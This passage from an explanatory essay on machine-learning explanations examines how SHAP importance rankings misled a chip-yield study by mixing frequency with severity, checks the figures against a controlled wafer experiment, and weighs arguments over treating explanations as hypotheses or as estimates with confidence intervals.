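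The researchers trained boosted trees to predict the yield and added up the average absolute SHAP values of the measurements from each step. An implantation step, which alters the conductivity of the silicon, came first with 4.18, and an etching step came second with 2.30. The same two steps ranked highest in a random forest, whose ranking of all the steps had a correlation of 0.93 with that of the boosted trees. A Lasso found one measurement from the implantation step and missed the etching step.

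Several machines could perform each step. By average SHAP value, the best implantation machine was about 16 points better than the worst, and the best etching machine was about 15 points better than the worst. The company then split a new batch of 24 silicon wafers into four groups of six and processed them identically except for which implantation and etching machines it used. The table shows the yields.

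| | Worst etching machine | Best etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst implantation machine** | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| **Best implantation machine** | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Both steps could affect the yield, so SHAP had identified a real problem that the Lasso missed. But its ranking was wrong for deciding which change would help more. Changing only the etching machine raised the yield by 47.5 points, compared with 12.4 points for changing only the implantation machine.

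Senoner and colleagues explain that the company had used the bad implantation machines more often than the bad etching machines. Average absolute SHAP values depend on both how often a problem occurs and how serious it is, so a moderate problem in many batches can outrank a severe one in a few. This explains the ranking of the steps but not why the gaps between machines were similar. A fairer comparison uses the Shapley formula to divide the experiment's total gain of 47.8 points between the two steps. Implantation adds 12.4 points if it changes first and 0.3 if it changes second, averaging about 6. Etching adds 47.5 or 35.4, averaging about 41. In the model, the two gaps were 16 and 15.

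Some of the difference may be chance, since each group had only six wafers and all came from one batch. The researchers say the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the two separate gains because a damaged chip can't be repaired. But if that were the whole reason, better implantation would help *more* once the etching problem was fixed, because the etching machine would no longer ruin chips that implantation had spared. Instead it helped less, by 0.3 points rather than 12.4, so either chance or some interaction between the machines must have played a part.

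The study's best-known figure, a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, comes from a weaker comparison, between the group with both changes and the average of past batches rather than the control group. The group with both changes had a yield of 86.0, and about half of the past batches had done better than 85.5, probably because most had already gone through the better machines. Yield loss fell by 51.3% in a later application to another product, but this figure compares the months before and after the change, so other changes in the factory may have contributed.

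Engineers also found plausible mechanisms. The bad implantation machines shed particles, and one type of etching machine scratched wafers while loading them. These mechanisms make it more likely that the experiment's result will hold for other batches. The experiment doesn't show how reliable the SHAP ranking was in general, because the company didn't test any low-ranking steps.

### Hypotheses or estimates

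Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations to propose hypotheses about the world and other methods to confirm them. They cite the restaurant study and the chip study as good examples. Martin and Haufe are similarly sceptical, calling it an illusion that people can interpret importance scores unambiguously without causal knowledge. Freiesleben and colleagues argue instead that an explanation can be a proper estimate, with a confidence interval, if the analyst first decides what it should estimate.

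The 81 simulations are weaker evidence against the second view than they appear. They tested whether explanations of single models recover the coefficients and shape of the true function, without any intervals. Freiesleben and colleagues don't claim that SHAP can do this. When their procedure estimates an association between measured features, it is ordinary statistics, and it would be odd to call the result a mere hypothesis because a neural network was involved.

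Confidence intervals cover variation between samples and models, but not errors that all of them share. For complaints, the interval would narrow around 0.5 even though the true effect is zero. The intervals in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* also allow for unmeasured variables, but only up to a limit that the analyst has to choose.

The advice to treat explanations as hypotheses is safer for causal claims, but a follow-up is useful only if it adds something the explanation lacked. Wang and colleagues list regression as one follow-up method, yet a regression on the same customers and features would give the same 0.5. The advice also treats all hypotheses alike, although a pattern that appears in every refit and in a second population deserves more confidence, and a larger share of the research budget, than one that appeared in a single run.

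A list of promising steps was enough for Hitachi ABB, because it needed two candidates out of 200 and a wrong choice would have wasted one batch of wafers. Confidence intervals around 4.18 and 2.30 would not have shown that etching was the more serious problem. Those numbers measure how much each step contributed to past variation, but the company wanted to know what would happen if it switched machines.
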